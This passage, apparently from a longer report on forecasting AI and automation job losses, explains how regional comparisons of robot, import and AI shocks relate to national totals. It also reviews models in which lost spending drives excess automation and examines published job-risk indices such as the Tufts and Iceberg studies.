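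House prices don't always fall when an industrial site closes, because the air may become cleaner and the area more pleasant. *Is There a Local Green Dividend* (2024), a study of industrial shutdowns in Germany, cites US research in which the retirement of coal-burning power units raised nearby house prices. Those retirements had a negligible effect on local employment. When many people lose their income in a closure, that loss may affect house prices more than the cleaner air does. A forecaster therefore can't infer from stable house prices that few people lost work.

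Lower incomes and home values also reduce tax revenue. Autor and colleagues cite research by Feler and Senses, who found that import competition reduced local tax revenue and public services in the years up to 2007. Poorer services could discourage new businesses, and a county that collects less tax may also have to lay off teachers or road crews. These additional job losses may come several years after the original layoffs, so a five-year study could miss them.

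The effect on schools depends heavily on who moves. In the zones exposed to Chinese imports, the number of children eventually grew, and so did school employment, while coal counties cut education spending as fewer people moved in. A forecaster who applied either result to a different region could get the direction of the change wrong.

### Choosing a date and a group to count

A forecast of regional job losses has to give a date, and usually more than one, because the result can change with the end date. In the exposed zones, a count would show a loss of jobs if it ended in 2010 but a gain if it ended in 2019. Bartik and Sotherland estimate that even the ordinary local multiplier rises for about two years and then falls.

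A useful forecast would give one figure for the first few years, when spending losses are probably near their largest, and another for ten years or more, after people have had time to move. The Appalachian counties were still losing graduates two decades after the layoffs of the 1980s, so even ten years may be too short for a remote region.

The multiplier also has to match the time since the jobs were lost. Suppose automation eliminates 100 jobs a year in a region for ten years. Multiplying all 1,000 by Bartik and Sotherland's two-year figure of 1.03 would give 1,030 additional losses in the tenth year. But most of the direct losses happened more than two years earlier, and the same estimates imply that some of the additional jobs lost as a result have already returned.

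The forecaster must specify whether the count covers a place or a group of people. A county planning its school budget needs to know how many jobs and residents it will have, regardless of who those residents are. A government that wants to compensate workers needs to follow the people who lost their jobs, including those who moved away, and to record what they earn as well as whether they work. If it counted only jobs in the region, it could count a young nurse's new job as making up for the one a machinist lost.

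Following laid-off workers also leaves out young people who would have been hired if the jobs had still existed. To include them, a forecaster has to estimate how many people would have entered the occupation without automation, and then find out what they do instead.

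## Why regional estimates do not add up to a national total

Much of the evidence on indirect effects comes from comparing regions hit hard by a shock with regions hit less hard. These comparisons measure how much worse the harder-hit regions did, but not how many jobs the whole country lost, because they leave out anything that helped or hurt both groups equally.

### One gap, four national totals

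Suppose a country consists of two regions, each with 100,000 working-age adults. Over ten years, factories in Region A install three robots per 1,000 workers and factories in Region B install one. Employment grows by 2,000 fewer jobs in Region A than in Region B. With data on many such regions, an economist would estimate

change in jobs = a + b × robots per 1,000 workers + error

In this example *b* is −1,000, because two extra robots per 1,000 workers go with 2,000 fewer jobs. But the robots may also have had effects that both regions shared. Cheaper factory goods leave households everywhere with more money for other things. If layoffs weaken the economy, the central bank may cut interest rates, which helps builders in both regions. These effects are part of *a*, along with everything else that changed employment in both regions, such as population growth or a recession, and the regression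 can't separate them.

| Effect of robots on both regions alike | Region A | Region B | Gap | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminates 1,000 jobs in each | −4,000 | −2,000 | 2,000 | −6,000 |
| None | −3,000 | −1,000 | 2,000 | −4,000 |
| Adds 2,000 jobs in each | −1,000 | +1,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Adds 3,000 jobs in each | 0 | +2,000 | 2,000 | +2,000 |

The regression gives the same *b* in every row. A forecaster who multiplies *b* by the number of robots in each region and adds up the results gets a national loss of 4,000 jobs. That total is right only if the robots had no effect shared across regions.

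Links between regions cause further errors. If 1,000 jobs move from Region A to Region B, the gap between the two regions' employment changes is 2,000, although the country has lost no jobs. The gap can also understate the national loss. If laid-off workers in Region A buy less from factories in Region B, employment falls in Region B too, which narrows the gap while adding to the national loss.

### Industrial robots in the United States

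*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimates both a regional gap and a national total. It compares 722 US commuting zones between 1990 and 2007. It defines robots as machines that need no operator and that a factory can reprogram for different manual tasks, such as welding or packaging. The country added about one such robot per 1,000 workers from 1993 to 2007.

The robot data covered industries rather than places, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used a shift-share measure. It was based on the growth in robots per worker in each industry, minus the part that reflected growth in the industry's output. Zones that made cars scored highest because car makers used 38 percent of all robots.

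"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" used robot growth in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden as an instrument to exclude adoption that reflected an American industry's own troubles. These countries were ahead of the United States in robotics. The commuting zones that later received the most robots had shown no unusual trends in employment or wages from 1970 to 1990.

One additional robot per 1,000 workers reduced the share of a zone's population with a private-sector job by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77 percent, compared with zones that added none. The employment loss is about six jobs per robot. Extending the comparison to 2014 reduces the loss to about four jobs per robot but increases the wage effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that lower wages may have brought some of the jobs back.

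Most of the lost jobs were outside manufacturing. In a closely related estimate, the employment rate fell by 0.45 points, and manufacturing accounted for only 0.16 points of that. The rest of the fall was in industries that sell locally, such as construction, retail and personal services. That is about 1.8 other jobs lost for each manufacturing job, far more than the 0.5 that seemed reasonable for an average US job.

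One reason may be that pay also fell. With about 1 percent fewer jobs and 0.77 percent lower hourly wages, a zone's total pay falls by nearly 2 percent, so people who keep their jobs also spend less. The manufacturing figure is also net, so if other local factories hired some of the displaced workers, the direct loss was larger than 0.16 points and the true ratio is lower.

### From six jobs per robot to 3.3

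Acemoglu and Restrepo do not present six jobs per robot as a national figure. When a factory installs robots, customers in other zones pay less for its goods, and owners in other zones receive some of the profits. Both add to spending in places that have no robots. To estimate how much this offsets, they built a model in which commuting zones trade with one another, using these values:

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
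|---|---|---|
| Cost saving when robots replace workers | 30 percent | Industry evidence |
| Work one robot does | That of three workers | Engineering studies |
| Share of spending on goods traded between zones | 25 percent | Manufacturing's share of jobs |
| Share of production costs for work that people or robots do | 67 percent | Labor's share of income |
| Labor's initial share of that work | 99.16 percent | Number of robots in 1993 |
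| Switching between the same goods from different zones | A 1 percent price cut raises relative sales by 5 percent | Trade research |
| Switching between industries | Spending shares stay fixed | Earlier estimates |
| Response to unearned income | People use 10 percent of it to work less | A study of lottery players |

They then set how strongly employment responds to pay, and how easily the supply of robots can grow, so that the model would reproduce the local estimates. The supply of robots turned out to have fairly limited room to grow, partly because specialist local firms install and program them. Those firms and the robot makers therefore keep much of the gain that would otherwise lower prices.

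In the completed model, one more robot per 1,000 workers reduces the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. That is a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 jobs in total. The model implies that robots added about 0.19 points to *a* in the equation above, which offsets roughly half of the local loss.

The results changed little when Acemoglu and Restrepo tried other plausible values for five of the eight assumptions. The model also implies a 136 percent increase in robot use, close to the actual 139 percent.

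The model's treatment of unemployment is more questionable. People in it work less only because work pays less, so nobody looks for a job and fails to find one. Three quarters of their spending goes to local services, whose prices fall along with local wages, so a 0.77 percent wage cut reduces what an hour's pay can buy by only about 0.2 percent. The model can therefore match the observed 1 percent fall in employment only if people are very sensitive to pay, with employment falling by about 6 percent for each 1 percent loss of buying power. If many people in the hard-hit zones wanted work at the going wage and couldn't get it, the model's estimate of how much a rise in national income would help them may be wrong.

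The model also leaves out interest rate cuts by a central bank and new kinds of work that firms might create for displaced workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution about the national estimates than about the local ones. They still use the national estimate to project that the employment rate would be about 1 percentage point lower if the United States added 5.25 robots per 1,000 workers between 2015 and 2025, as in the faster of two scenarios from Boston Consulting Group. But they warn that the effect per robot may change once robots are common.

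### Germany lost factory jobs but gained service jobs

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied much the same method to 402 German regions from 1994 to 2014. Germany is far ahead of the United States in robotics, and the average region added 4.6 robots per 1,000 workers.

The table compares the two countries. The US split is approximate because it comes from applying manufacturing's share in the related estimate to the total of six jobs.

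| Change in jobs per additional robot | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | About −2 | −1.7 |
| All other industries | About −4 | +2.0 |
| Total | About −6 | +0.3 |

Each robot therefore eliminated a similar number of factory jobs in both countries, and almost all of the difference is in jobs outside manufacturing. The estimated German gain in those jobs is imprecise and could be zero. But even with the wider of the study's two margins of error, the 95 percent confidence interval for the German total runs from a loss of about four jobs per robot to a gain of almost five, which excludes a loss of six.

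One possible reason is that German manufacturers laid off few people, so restaurants and shops had less reason to cut staff. In regions with more robots, factory workers were more likely to stay at their original plant, often in a new and better-paid role. Manufacturing shrank mainly because it hired fewer young people, who started their careers in services instead. Dauth and colleagues suggest that the cost of firing workers encouraged employers to retrain them, and they found that job losses were concentrated where unions were weaker.

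This could explain why local services didn't shrink, but not why other industries added jobs. Employment in hotels, restaurants and hairdressing hardly changed, and most of the gain was in business services such as IT, cleaning and security. Firms that became more productive may have bought more of these services. Dauth and colleagues also raise the possibility that firms outsourced work they used to do themselves. A cleaner who moves from a car maker's payroll to a contractor's counts as one lost manufacturing job and one new service job, although the work hasn't changed.

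Exports may matter too. The service gains came from regions where car makers installed robots, and Germany sells many of its cars abroad. A car maker that cuts its costs can win foreign customers, which brings new income into the country.

The study does not establish which of these explanations accounts for the difference from the United States. It also compares regions with one another, so it does not show that robots left total German employment unchanged. If car makers' exports raised demand for services throughout Germany, the comparison would miss that gain.

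### Adding up industries instead of regions

Comparisons between industries have the same problem, because they do not show how productivity growth affects total employment. In the data that Autor and Salomons collected for 19 countries, employment grew more slowly in industries with faster productivity growth, yet total employment grew in every country between 1970 and 2007.

Autor and Salomons estimated the missing effects separately. They first added the productivity growth of each industry's suppliers and customers to the regression. On the study's standardized scale, an industry's own productivity growth had an effect of −0.95 on its employment, and its suppliers' productivity growth had an effect of +0.97. These two numbers can't be compared directly because each is the effect of a typical change in a different variable. The comparable figures are the annual ones given earlier, a loss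 of 0.22 percent and a gain of 0.35 percent through customer industries.

The regression still left out national demand, because it controlled for differences between countries and years. In a second regression without those controls, employment in a given industry grew by about 0.6 percent when the country's output grew by 1 percent. Autor and Salomons used this result to estimate how much each industry's productivity growth raised employment elsewhere. This supplies part of the missing *a*, but it depends on the least reliable of their estimates.

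Autor and Salomons also say that their study can't show whether robots or AI replace more labor than earlier technologies did.

*Racing With or Against the Machine?* (Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn, 2019) examines how technology that replaces routine work, such as clerical jobs and machine operation, affected employment in 238 regions of 27 European countries from 1999 to 2010. In regions where the initial share of routine jobs was one percentage point higher, annual employment growth was 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points lower in tradable industries and about 0.2 points higher in other industries. Total employment showed no clear difference.

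They then used a model to estimate the total for Europe through three channels:

- Firms replace routine workers as computers and other equipment become cheaper, which reduces employment.
- Lower costs reduce prices, so tradable industries sell more and need more workers.
- The extra income leads to more spending on local services, which hire too.

The two gains together were larger than the loss, so employment rose overall. But this result assumes that people spend profits and other non-wage income in the region. When Gregory and colleagues counted only spending from wages, the total effect on labor demand was half as large. The published version, Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn-Weilage (2022), again found strong displacement and gave more attention to trade between regions.

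### Estimating the links between regions

Adão, Arkolakis and Esposito (2023), in *General Equilibrium Effects in Space*, call the difficulty the "missing intercept" problem, after the statistical name for *a*. Their solution is to estimate how a shock in one place affects others:

change in a zone = effect of its own shock + effects of the shocks in all other zones

The 722 commuting zones have more than half a million separate links between them, too many to estimate one by one. Adão and colleagues used a model of trade between zones to describe all of these links with a few numbers, which they estimated from the effects of Chinese import competition.

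They found that the links between zones made the losses worse. Employment and wages grew more slowly in zones near others that faced strong import competition. Zones that bought more of the goods that became cheaper did not gain jobs relative to other zones. They estimate that Chinese competition eliminated about 3 million US jobs in total between 1990 and 2007. For the median worker, cheaper goods roughly made up for lower pay, but many zones were worse off.

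Their estimate is about ten times as large as those from earlier models of the same kind. According to Adão and colleagues, those models predicted much smaller differences between zones than economists had observed. One reason is that the models assumed employment responds little or not at all to wages. Another is that they left out *agglomeration*, the tendency of firms to become more productive when other firms are nearby and less productive when those firms leave.

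This is a good reason to distrust the earlier models, but it doesn't prove that the new total is right. A model can match the differences between zones and still be wrong about the change they all shared. The new total depends on the model describing the links between zones correctly, and it would leave out the effect of an interest-rate cut that helped every zone.

*Trade Shocks and the Changing Economic Geography of the US*, a talk on a different spatial model, reports nearly the opposite result for 2001 to 2007. It describes each zone by its market access, which reflects how well local firms can reach buyers and how much competition they face. A surviving factory may benefit when rivals in other regions shrink, and it may buy cheaper parts. On average, these gains offset the direct job losses. The two models give different answers about whether links between places add to the losses or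 reduce them, even though both cover the same event in the same 722 zones.

### Did economists misread the import studies?

*You Autor Know* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, argues that people have widely misunderstood the research on Chinese imports by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, partly because of the economists' own claims. The economists estimated that a region's manufacturing employment fell by 0.6 percentage points for every $1,000 of imports per worker. They multiplied this by the growth in imports between 2000 and 2007, $1,839 per worker, and attributed the resulting national fall of 1.1 points to China. AEI objects that the national figure doesn't follow from the regional estimate, because cheap Chinese parts might have helped manufacturers in every region, and comparing regions would not show it.

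The same objection applies to Acemoglu and colleagues' estimate of 2.4 million lost jobs, which assumes that a zone without import exposure lost no jobs. Ugolini (2026) similarly criticizes the early studies for overlooking how shocks spread across sectors and regions.

AEI also lists studies that found smaller differences between zones. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, for example, revised the method and found a 55 percent smaller effect on manufacturing. That is a reason to lower *b*, but it doesn't provide an estimate of *a*. Magyari's research on firms is more relevant to the national total. Manufacturers that faced more Chinese competition expanded their manufacturing workforce relative to other firms, apparently by shifting work to plants in less affected industries. If some of those plants were in other zones, the regional comparison counted jobs that had moved as national losses.

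AEI also argues that some of the factory jobs might have disappeared even without China's rise. American stores might have imported more from Vietnam and other countries, and manufacturers might have automated faster.

Acemoglu and colleagues, by contrast, expect the national effects that regional estimates miss to add to the losses, and Adão and colleagues' results support this. The market-access study and Wang and co-authors' findings suggest that these effects reduce the losses.

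The critics are right that comparing regions can't produce a national total without further assumptions, but nor can it show that the national loss was small. A forecaster can safely cite these studies for the gap between hard-hit places and others, but should present any national figure as the result of a particular model.

### Early AI adoption and the national total

Huang (2025), an economist at the International Monetary Fund, applies the robot method to AI in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, comparing the same 722 commuting zones from 2010 to 2021. The study defines AI as machine learning, machine vision, language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. Huang combined each zone's industry mix with government survey data on the share of firms in each industry that used these technologies in 2021, and used European adoption data as an instrument.

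The employment rate fell 1.25 percentage points more in a zone at the 75th percentile of AI adoption than in a zone at the 25th percentile, and the average wage fell about 3 percent relative to that in the lower-adoption zone. The losses were largest in manufacturing and low-skill services and among middle-skill workers. The results held when Huang ended the comparison in 2019, before the pandemic.

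To estimate the national effect, Huang built a model in which firms pay a fixed cost to adopt AI and then produce more cheaply. The model reproduces the regional gaps exactly, but its national result depends on how much money AI saves. For each additional firm per thousand that adopts AI, the change in the national employment rate ranges from −0.20 to +0.15 percentage points. The rate falls when savings are small, as with the "so-so technologies" that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe. It rises by 0.14 points when savings are 27 percent, Huang's main assumption.

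That assumption is close to the 30 percent cost saving that Acemoglu and Restrepo used for robots, but they found a national loss. Similar regional evidence and cost savings can therefore lead to opposite national results, depending on the rest of the model.

The size of Huang's estimates is also a reason to doubt them. In the model, one more adopting firm in a thousand raises national output by 2.3 to 5.5 percent. If the effect were proportional, adoption by one firm in a hundred would raise output by more than 20 percent, far too much for the AI of the 2010s. The estimates could be this large because AI adopters are much larger than the average firm, or because zones with many of them differed in ways the study couldn't control for.

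Huang's analysis does not extend beyond 2022, and ChatGPT appeared in November of that year, so the estimates leave out generative AI, including the systems that now write software and answer customers. Huang notes that economists could apply the same method to these systems once they have data on which industries use them.

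## When lost spending leads firms to automate more

Most forecasts start with a number of automated jobs and then count the further job losses that follow. In two models from 2026, that starting number depends on spending. Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that firms automate too much because each one bears only a small part of the lost spending its layoffs cause. In Banerjee and Wang's *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), weak sales can push firms to automate, and the resulting layoffs weaken sales further. If so, a forecast that takes automation as given would miss some direct job losses, as well as losses at shops and suppliers.

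### Ten firms with the same customers

In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, identical firms sell to the same customers, including the firms' workers, and split the sales equally. Suppose ten firms have 100 jobs each. Each job pays $50,000 a year, and AI can do the work for $10,000, saving $40,000. Displaced workers replace a quarter of their lost pay, and workers spend 80 percent of their income on the ten firms' products. Each automated job therefore reduces the firms' total sales by $30,000. The firm that automated the job loses only a tenth of this, or $3,000, and its nine rivals together lose the other $27,000.

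Firms automate the easiest jobs first. Setting up the AI costs almost nothing for the first job and $50,000 a year for the last. Each firm continues until the next job would cost more to set up than the firm would gain:

share each firm automates = (saving − own lost sales) ÷ set-up cost of the last job = (40,000 − 3,000) ÷ 50,000 = 74 percent

If the ten firms decided together, they would count all the lost sales:

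share that maximizes total profit = (40,000 − 30,000) ÷ 50,000 = 20 percent

At 20 percent, each firm earns $100,000 a year more than if nobody had automated, but at 74 percent, each earns about $629,000 less. Owners and workers both lose in the second case, but no firm can avoid this loss by holding back, because it would still suffer from its rivals' layoffs and would give up its own savings. For the same reason, a promise among the firms to automate less would not hold.

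In this model, falling sales do not prompt further automation. Each firm automates 74 percent of its jobs whatever the others do. Firms mistakenly ignore most of the damage, and this mistake gets worse as the number of firms grows.

### A tax on each automated job

Falk and Tsoukalas propose charging each firm for the sales its rivals lose when it automates. In the example, a tax of $27,000 per automated job would reduce automation from 74 to 20 percent. A universal basic income would not reduce automation. Everyone receives it whether or not they lose a job, so it raises every firm's sales but doesn't change what a firm gains by automating one more job. A tax on profits wouldn't change the decision either, because the choice that earns the most before the tax also earns the most after it.

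Retraining and wage insurance help by narrowing the gap between the share firms automate and the share that would be best for all firms together. If displaced workers recovered half their pay instead of a quarter, firms would automate 76 percent and the best share would be 40 percent, so the gap would shrink from 54 points to 36. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation.

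Falk and Tsoukalas later softened their wording slightly. Their March 2026 abstract said that only an automation tax could correct the problem. The version that the political writer John Ganz quoted that August in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I* (2026) dropped "only" but still said that the other remedies could not eliminate the excess.

The model leaves out several ways for money to return to the firms. It counts payments to AI companies as lost to the firms' customers, and its basic version also counts profits as lost. If owners spent half their profits on the ten firms' products, each firm would automate 69 percent instead of 74. Falling wages also reduce the excess automation but don't eliminate it.

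When AI produces more per task, prices in the model fall in proportion and total sales stay the same, because sales depend on what people earn. But each firm has a new reason to automate, to take customers from the others, so Falk and Tsoukalas find that more productive AI increases excess automation. They acknowledge that their measure, which uses dollar incomes, understates what people gain from lower prices. Customers could therefore be better off even where profits and wages fall.

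The excess can also disappear if AI is cheap enough. If set-up cost nothing and automating each job saved more than the $30,000 of sales it removed, the ten firms would want to automate everything even if they decided together. Workers would still lose their pay, but owners would have no reason to regret the outcome.

### A region that can settle in two ways

Banerjee and Wang study local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that already use AI. Each firm either keeps a full team to work alongside the AI or replaces part of the team with it. A full team does better work, which sells for more. But the firm must pay salaries even when business is slow, while AI fees rise and fall with orders. A full team is therefore worth its cost only if the firm sells enough.

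In the following example, all amounts are per firm in tens of thousands of dollars a year, so a full payroll of 60 is $600,000. AI can replace half of that payroll. Customers outside the region spend 80, and residents spend half their wages on local services. The firms' owners and the AI company are elsewhere. After paying AI fees, a firm keeps 80 cents of each sales dollar if it has its full staff and 50 cents if it has automated. Then

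local sales = 80 + 0.5 × wages

profit = share of sales kept × local sales − payroll

| | All firms keep their staff | All firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Local sales | 110 | 95 |
| AI fees | 22 | 47.5 |
| Profit | 28 | 17.5 |
| Profit of a single firm that does the opposite | 25 | 16 |

The example satisfies the paper's conditions, and both outcomes are stable. A firm that automates alone earns 25 instead of 28. If every other firm has automated, a firm that rebuilds its team alone earns 16 instead of 17.5, because a full staff is less profitable than automation when sales are only 95. Every firm would earn more if all of them rebuilt.

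Sales differ by 15 between the two outcomes, which is the ordinary spending loss from 30 in missing wages. Here, that loss also changes which choice is more profitable. Keeping staff and automating are equally profitable when sales are 100, which happens when a third of the firms keep their staff. If firms respond only to current profits, the region moves toward full staffing when more than a third keep their staff and toward full automation when fewer do.

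Firms' expectations of each other can also decide the outcome. Suppose firms reconsider their staffing every two years on average, discount future profits at 5 percent a year and pay nothing to switch. Banerjee and Wang's formulas then imply that if fewer than about 64 percent of firms have full teams, firms may either automate or rebuild their teams, depending on which they expect others to do. But if all firms still have their staff, expecting others to automate isn't enough to make them start automating.

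Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay those that keep their teams. When a third of the firms have full teams, each automated firm would pay 3 and each firm with a team would receive 6. The payments end once every firm has rebuilt its team, whereas Falk and Tsoukalas's tax must continue as long as displaced workers earn less than before. Rebuilding also costs money, and Banerjee and Wang find that letting automation continue may be better if few teams are left.

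They count the welfare of local workers and the service firms' owners, but not the AI company's. When all firms automate, wages fall by 30 and profits by 10.5, but AI fees rise by 25.5. A country where the AI company is based would therefore lose less than the region, and might not lose at all.

### How narrow the trap is

In the example, the region can settle in two ways only if AI can replace between 48 and 55 percent of payroll:

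upper limit = (0.80 − 0.50) × 110 ÷ 60 = 55 percent

lower limit = 55 percent ÷ (1 + 0.30 × 0.5) = 48 percent

Every firm keeps its staff below this range, and every firm automates above it no matter what the others do. Banerjee and Wang identify the case above the range as the one that Falk and Tsoukalas describe.

The trap also requires AI that barely pays for itself. At sales of 95, automating saves 30 in payroll but adds 28.5 in AI fees, which is close to what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technology." If AI were cheaper and automated firms kept 70 cents of each dollar, the upper limit would fall to 18 percent. With half of payroll replaceable, all firms would then automate, even in a busy region. Lost spending would no longer affect how many jobs end, so a forecaster could safely ignore it when counting direct losses.

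The next table shows how far each assumption can change, with the others held fixed, before full automation stops being stable in the example.

| Assumption | Full automation is no longer stable if |
|---|---|
| All AI fees leave the region | More than 10 percent of the fees return as local sales |
| Displaced workers replace none of their lost pay | They replace more than a third |
| All the firms' owners live elsewhere | Residents own more than half of each firm |
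| Wages stay the same | They fall by more than about 6 percent |
| Outside customers spend the same | They spend over 6 percent more when firms automate |

These thresholds are low partly because the example is near the lower limit of the range. If AI could replace 54 percent of payroll instead of 50, displaced workers would have to replace about 88 percent of their lost pay to rule out full automation.

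Banerjee and Wang's most important assumption is that AI fees go to a company outside the region. A firm undecided between workers and AI would save exactly as much in payroll as it would add in fees. If the AI company's staff and owners lived in the region and spent money there as other residents do, swapping wages for fees would leave local sales unchanged. If wages were also fixed and the service firms' owners lived elsewhere, the region could then settle in only one way, whatever share of payroll AI could replace. The trap is therefore more plausible for a small city that buys all its AI from elsewhere than for a whole country with large AI companies.

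They do test what happens when residents own all the service firms. Owners then spend part of the saved payroll locally, but AI fees still leave the region. In the example, two outcomes are stable when AI can replace 48–55 percent of payroll, and local ownership moves that range to 53–67 percent. This protects the example region, where AI can replace 50 percent, but the new range is wider and puts more of the other possible regions at risk. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, by contrast, spending by owners always reduces excess automation.

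Banerjee and Wang also find that the range shrinks as displaced workers replace more of their pay, though it disappears only when they replace all of it. Pay from a job outside the region also counts if the worker still spends it at home. In the federal survey described earlier, about two thirds of long-tenured displaced workers had jobs again within roughly three years. In ordinary times, many regions would therefore probably pass the one-third threshold in the example, but a sudden wave of layoffs across many offices would make this harder.

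When wages are flexible, lower pay makes it cheaper to rebuild a team but also reduces what workers spend. Banerjee and Wang find that the first effect is stronger, so the range shrinks.

None of the model's extensions allows quality-adjusted prices to fall. Rivals sell basic AI output at a fixed price, and established firms charge only enough extra to match the better quality of their work. If automation did lower prices, residents' wages would buy more. Outside customers might also spend more in the region, much as cheaper trucking attracted more freight in the trucking forecasts. In the example, an extra 5 in outside sales per firm would remove the trap if firms kept the same share of each sales dollar. But if outside customers bought the same services at lower prices, local sales would fall and the trap would be harder to escape.

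### Flexible prices and central banks

Other models leave out this feedback and test whether automation can still lower people's living standards. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) assumes that prices adjust until everything sells, so no firm fails for lack of customers. In this model, automation can still reduce total consumption if few households own the gains, workers find it harder to move into skilled jobs, and existing equipment quickly becomes obsolete. It raises consumption when productivity is higher and more households own the gains.

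Bayraktar calls the harmful case a stress test. It assumes, among other things, that automation about halfway up the model's scale roughly triples the rate at which existing equipment loses value, from 6 to about 18 percent a year. Using current data on AI adoption, investment and ownership, Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between the two cases. This supports the concern about who receives the income from automation, but it isn't evidence that lost sales cause more automation.

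Fornaro and Wolf (2026) add a central bank in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*. Workers in their model spend everything they earn, while the owners of capital save more as they get richer. Automation shifts income from workers to owners, so spending falls. Without a policy response, firms sell less and invest less, and the economy can slump even though it has become more productive. But if the central bank cuts interest rates enough to maintain full employment, the same technology produces a boom.

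Cutting interest rates to keep everyone employed causes inflation, because pay must fall relative to prices and employers rarely cut wages. Later, rates may reach zero before spending has recovered. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend employment subsidies, which make workers cheaper to hire and support their incomes. They do not predict a slump. In their model, firms always automate as much as the technology allows, so weak demand reduces investment and jobs without changing which tasks firms automate.

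In Banerjee and Wang's model, a central bank can do less to help the region, because the region shares its interest rate with the rest of the country. A local slump would not lead to a rate cut if other regions were doing well.

### Do downturns speed up automation?

Banerjee and Wang's model implies that a temporary loss of customers can cause permanent automation. In their example, all firms still employ their staff when outside spending falls from 80 to below 70. Sales drop below 100 and firms start to automate. If outside spending returns to 80, they stay automated because total local wages are now lower. Outside spending would have to exceed 85 before a single firm gained by rehiring its staff.

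Rosalsky (2026) writes in *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* that research on past recessions suggests downturns can accelerate automation. A well-known study, Hershbein and Kahn's *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018), compared online job advertisements across US metropolitan areas before and after the recession of 2007 to 2009. Employers in harder-hit areas raised their requirements for education, experience and skills more than employers elsewhere, and the difference lasted until at least 2015. Areas and firms that raised requirements more also tended to invest more in equipment.

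We would expect this pattern if a local slump led firms to replace routine work permanently. But job requirements are only an indirect sign of automation. Employers can also raise them when many people are looking for work, although that explanation fits less well with a difference that lasted for years. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020), Jaimovich and Siu found that US routine jobs disappeared mainly during recessions and did not return afterward. Some of those jobs would probably have disappeared a few years later anyway, so the recessions may have affected the timing of the losses more than the total.

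Neither study shows that lost household spending was the cause. Firms may also find a slump a convenient time to reorganize because they lose little output by doing so. Weak demand can also slow automation, because firms with falling sales have less money for new machines and can hire workers more cheaply. This effect may be weaker for AI that firms pay for by use, without buying equipment first.

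Layoff announcements are poor evidence for or against this feedback, because a firm that cuts staff over weak sales may prefer to credit AI. Fortune (2026) reported in January on an analysis by the forecasting firm Oxford Economics. The analysis argued that productivity growth should be accelerating if AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, and that it generally was not. To test for the feedback, economists would need to compare firms with similar access to AI in places where demand fell by different amounts for reasons unrelated to AI.

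Falk and Tsoukalas suggest watching for a different sign of trouble, falling profits in an industry where many firms are replacing workers with AI. Cost-cutting technology would normally raise profits. They propose looking first at customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, but say that job losses had not yet been large or fast enough to produce this pattern. They say their result describes a vulnerability in the economy, not a current crisis.

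## What forecasts of AI job losses count and leave out

Most published forecasts of AI job losses include nothing beyond direct losses. Some measure only how exposed jobs are to AI. Others count everyone who has to change jobs, including people who soon find another one. Before adding losses at suppliers and shops, a forecaster has to know what a published number already includes.

### The Tufts index

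In March 2026, the Digital Planet research group at Tufts University published the American AI Jobs Risk Index. The group's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* estimates that AI puts 9.3 million US jobs at risk over the next two to five years, with a range of 2.7 million to 19.5 million. Those 9.3 million jobs pay $757 billion a year. The index covers every metropolitan area and projects a loss of more than 600,000 jobs in New York.

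Digital Planet's *AI and the Emerging Geography of American Job Risk Methodology* explains the calculation. The researchers began with data on how people use two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. They estimated how heavily people use AI to automate each kind of task, relative to how common the task is, and assumed that the most automated tasks were already 25 percent automated. Then they moved every task the same distance along an S-shaped curve:

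| Share of a task automated at the start | Share automated in the forecast |
|---|---|
| 1% | 60% |
| 10% | 94% |
| 25% | 98% |

The forecast converts lost tasks into lost jobs using a relationship that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson estimated from changes in occupations over recent decades. It then lowers the estimated losses for occupations that involve physical work. Finally, it multiplies each occupation's loss rate by the number of people who do that job in each area. The loss rate for computer programmers is 55 percent, so the forecast projects 550 lost jobs in any city with 1,000 programmers.

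The researchers chose how far to move along the curve, and they say the distance has no fixed conversion into years. The period of two to five years is therefore their judgment, not a result of the calculation. The starting point is also out of date, because the usage data come from reports published in 2025 and AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

The method has no step for suppliers, household spending or migration. Digital Planet also left out new jobs because it considers the evidence on them too thin. The "net job loss" column in its industry table shows gross losses in the sense used here. Price effects enter only indirectly, through the historical relationship, which reflects any extra demand that came with past changes in the same occupation.

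Hotels and restaurants lose 84,000 jobs in the index, all of them directly to AI. The earlier household example allows a rough estimate of the indirect losses that the index leaves out. Dividing $757 billion by 9.3 million jobs gives about $81,000 per job, or $61,000 if taxes take a quarter. That is close to the $60,000 of lost income that eliminated 0.5 local service jobs in the example. At the same rate, 9.3 million direct losses would eliminate about 4.7 million more jobs.

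But this would happen only if no displaced workers received benefits or found other work, and nobody spent the money employers saved. Digital Planet makes a similar assumption when it suggests that displacement could reduce US household income by 2 to 15 percent. It counts the full former pay of everyone displaced and adds nothing for new jobs or profits.

### MIT's Iceberg Index

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) compares the skills of 151 million US workers with the abilities of more than 13,000 AI tools. It finds that AI could technically do work worth 11.7 percent of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion a year. This percentage measures exposure by adding up small parts of a great many jobs, so multiplying it by the number of workers, which gives almost 18 million, doesn't produce a count of threatened jobs. Chopra and colleagues compare the index to a map of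 earthquake zones, which identifies places at risk without predicting when an earthquake will happen.

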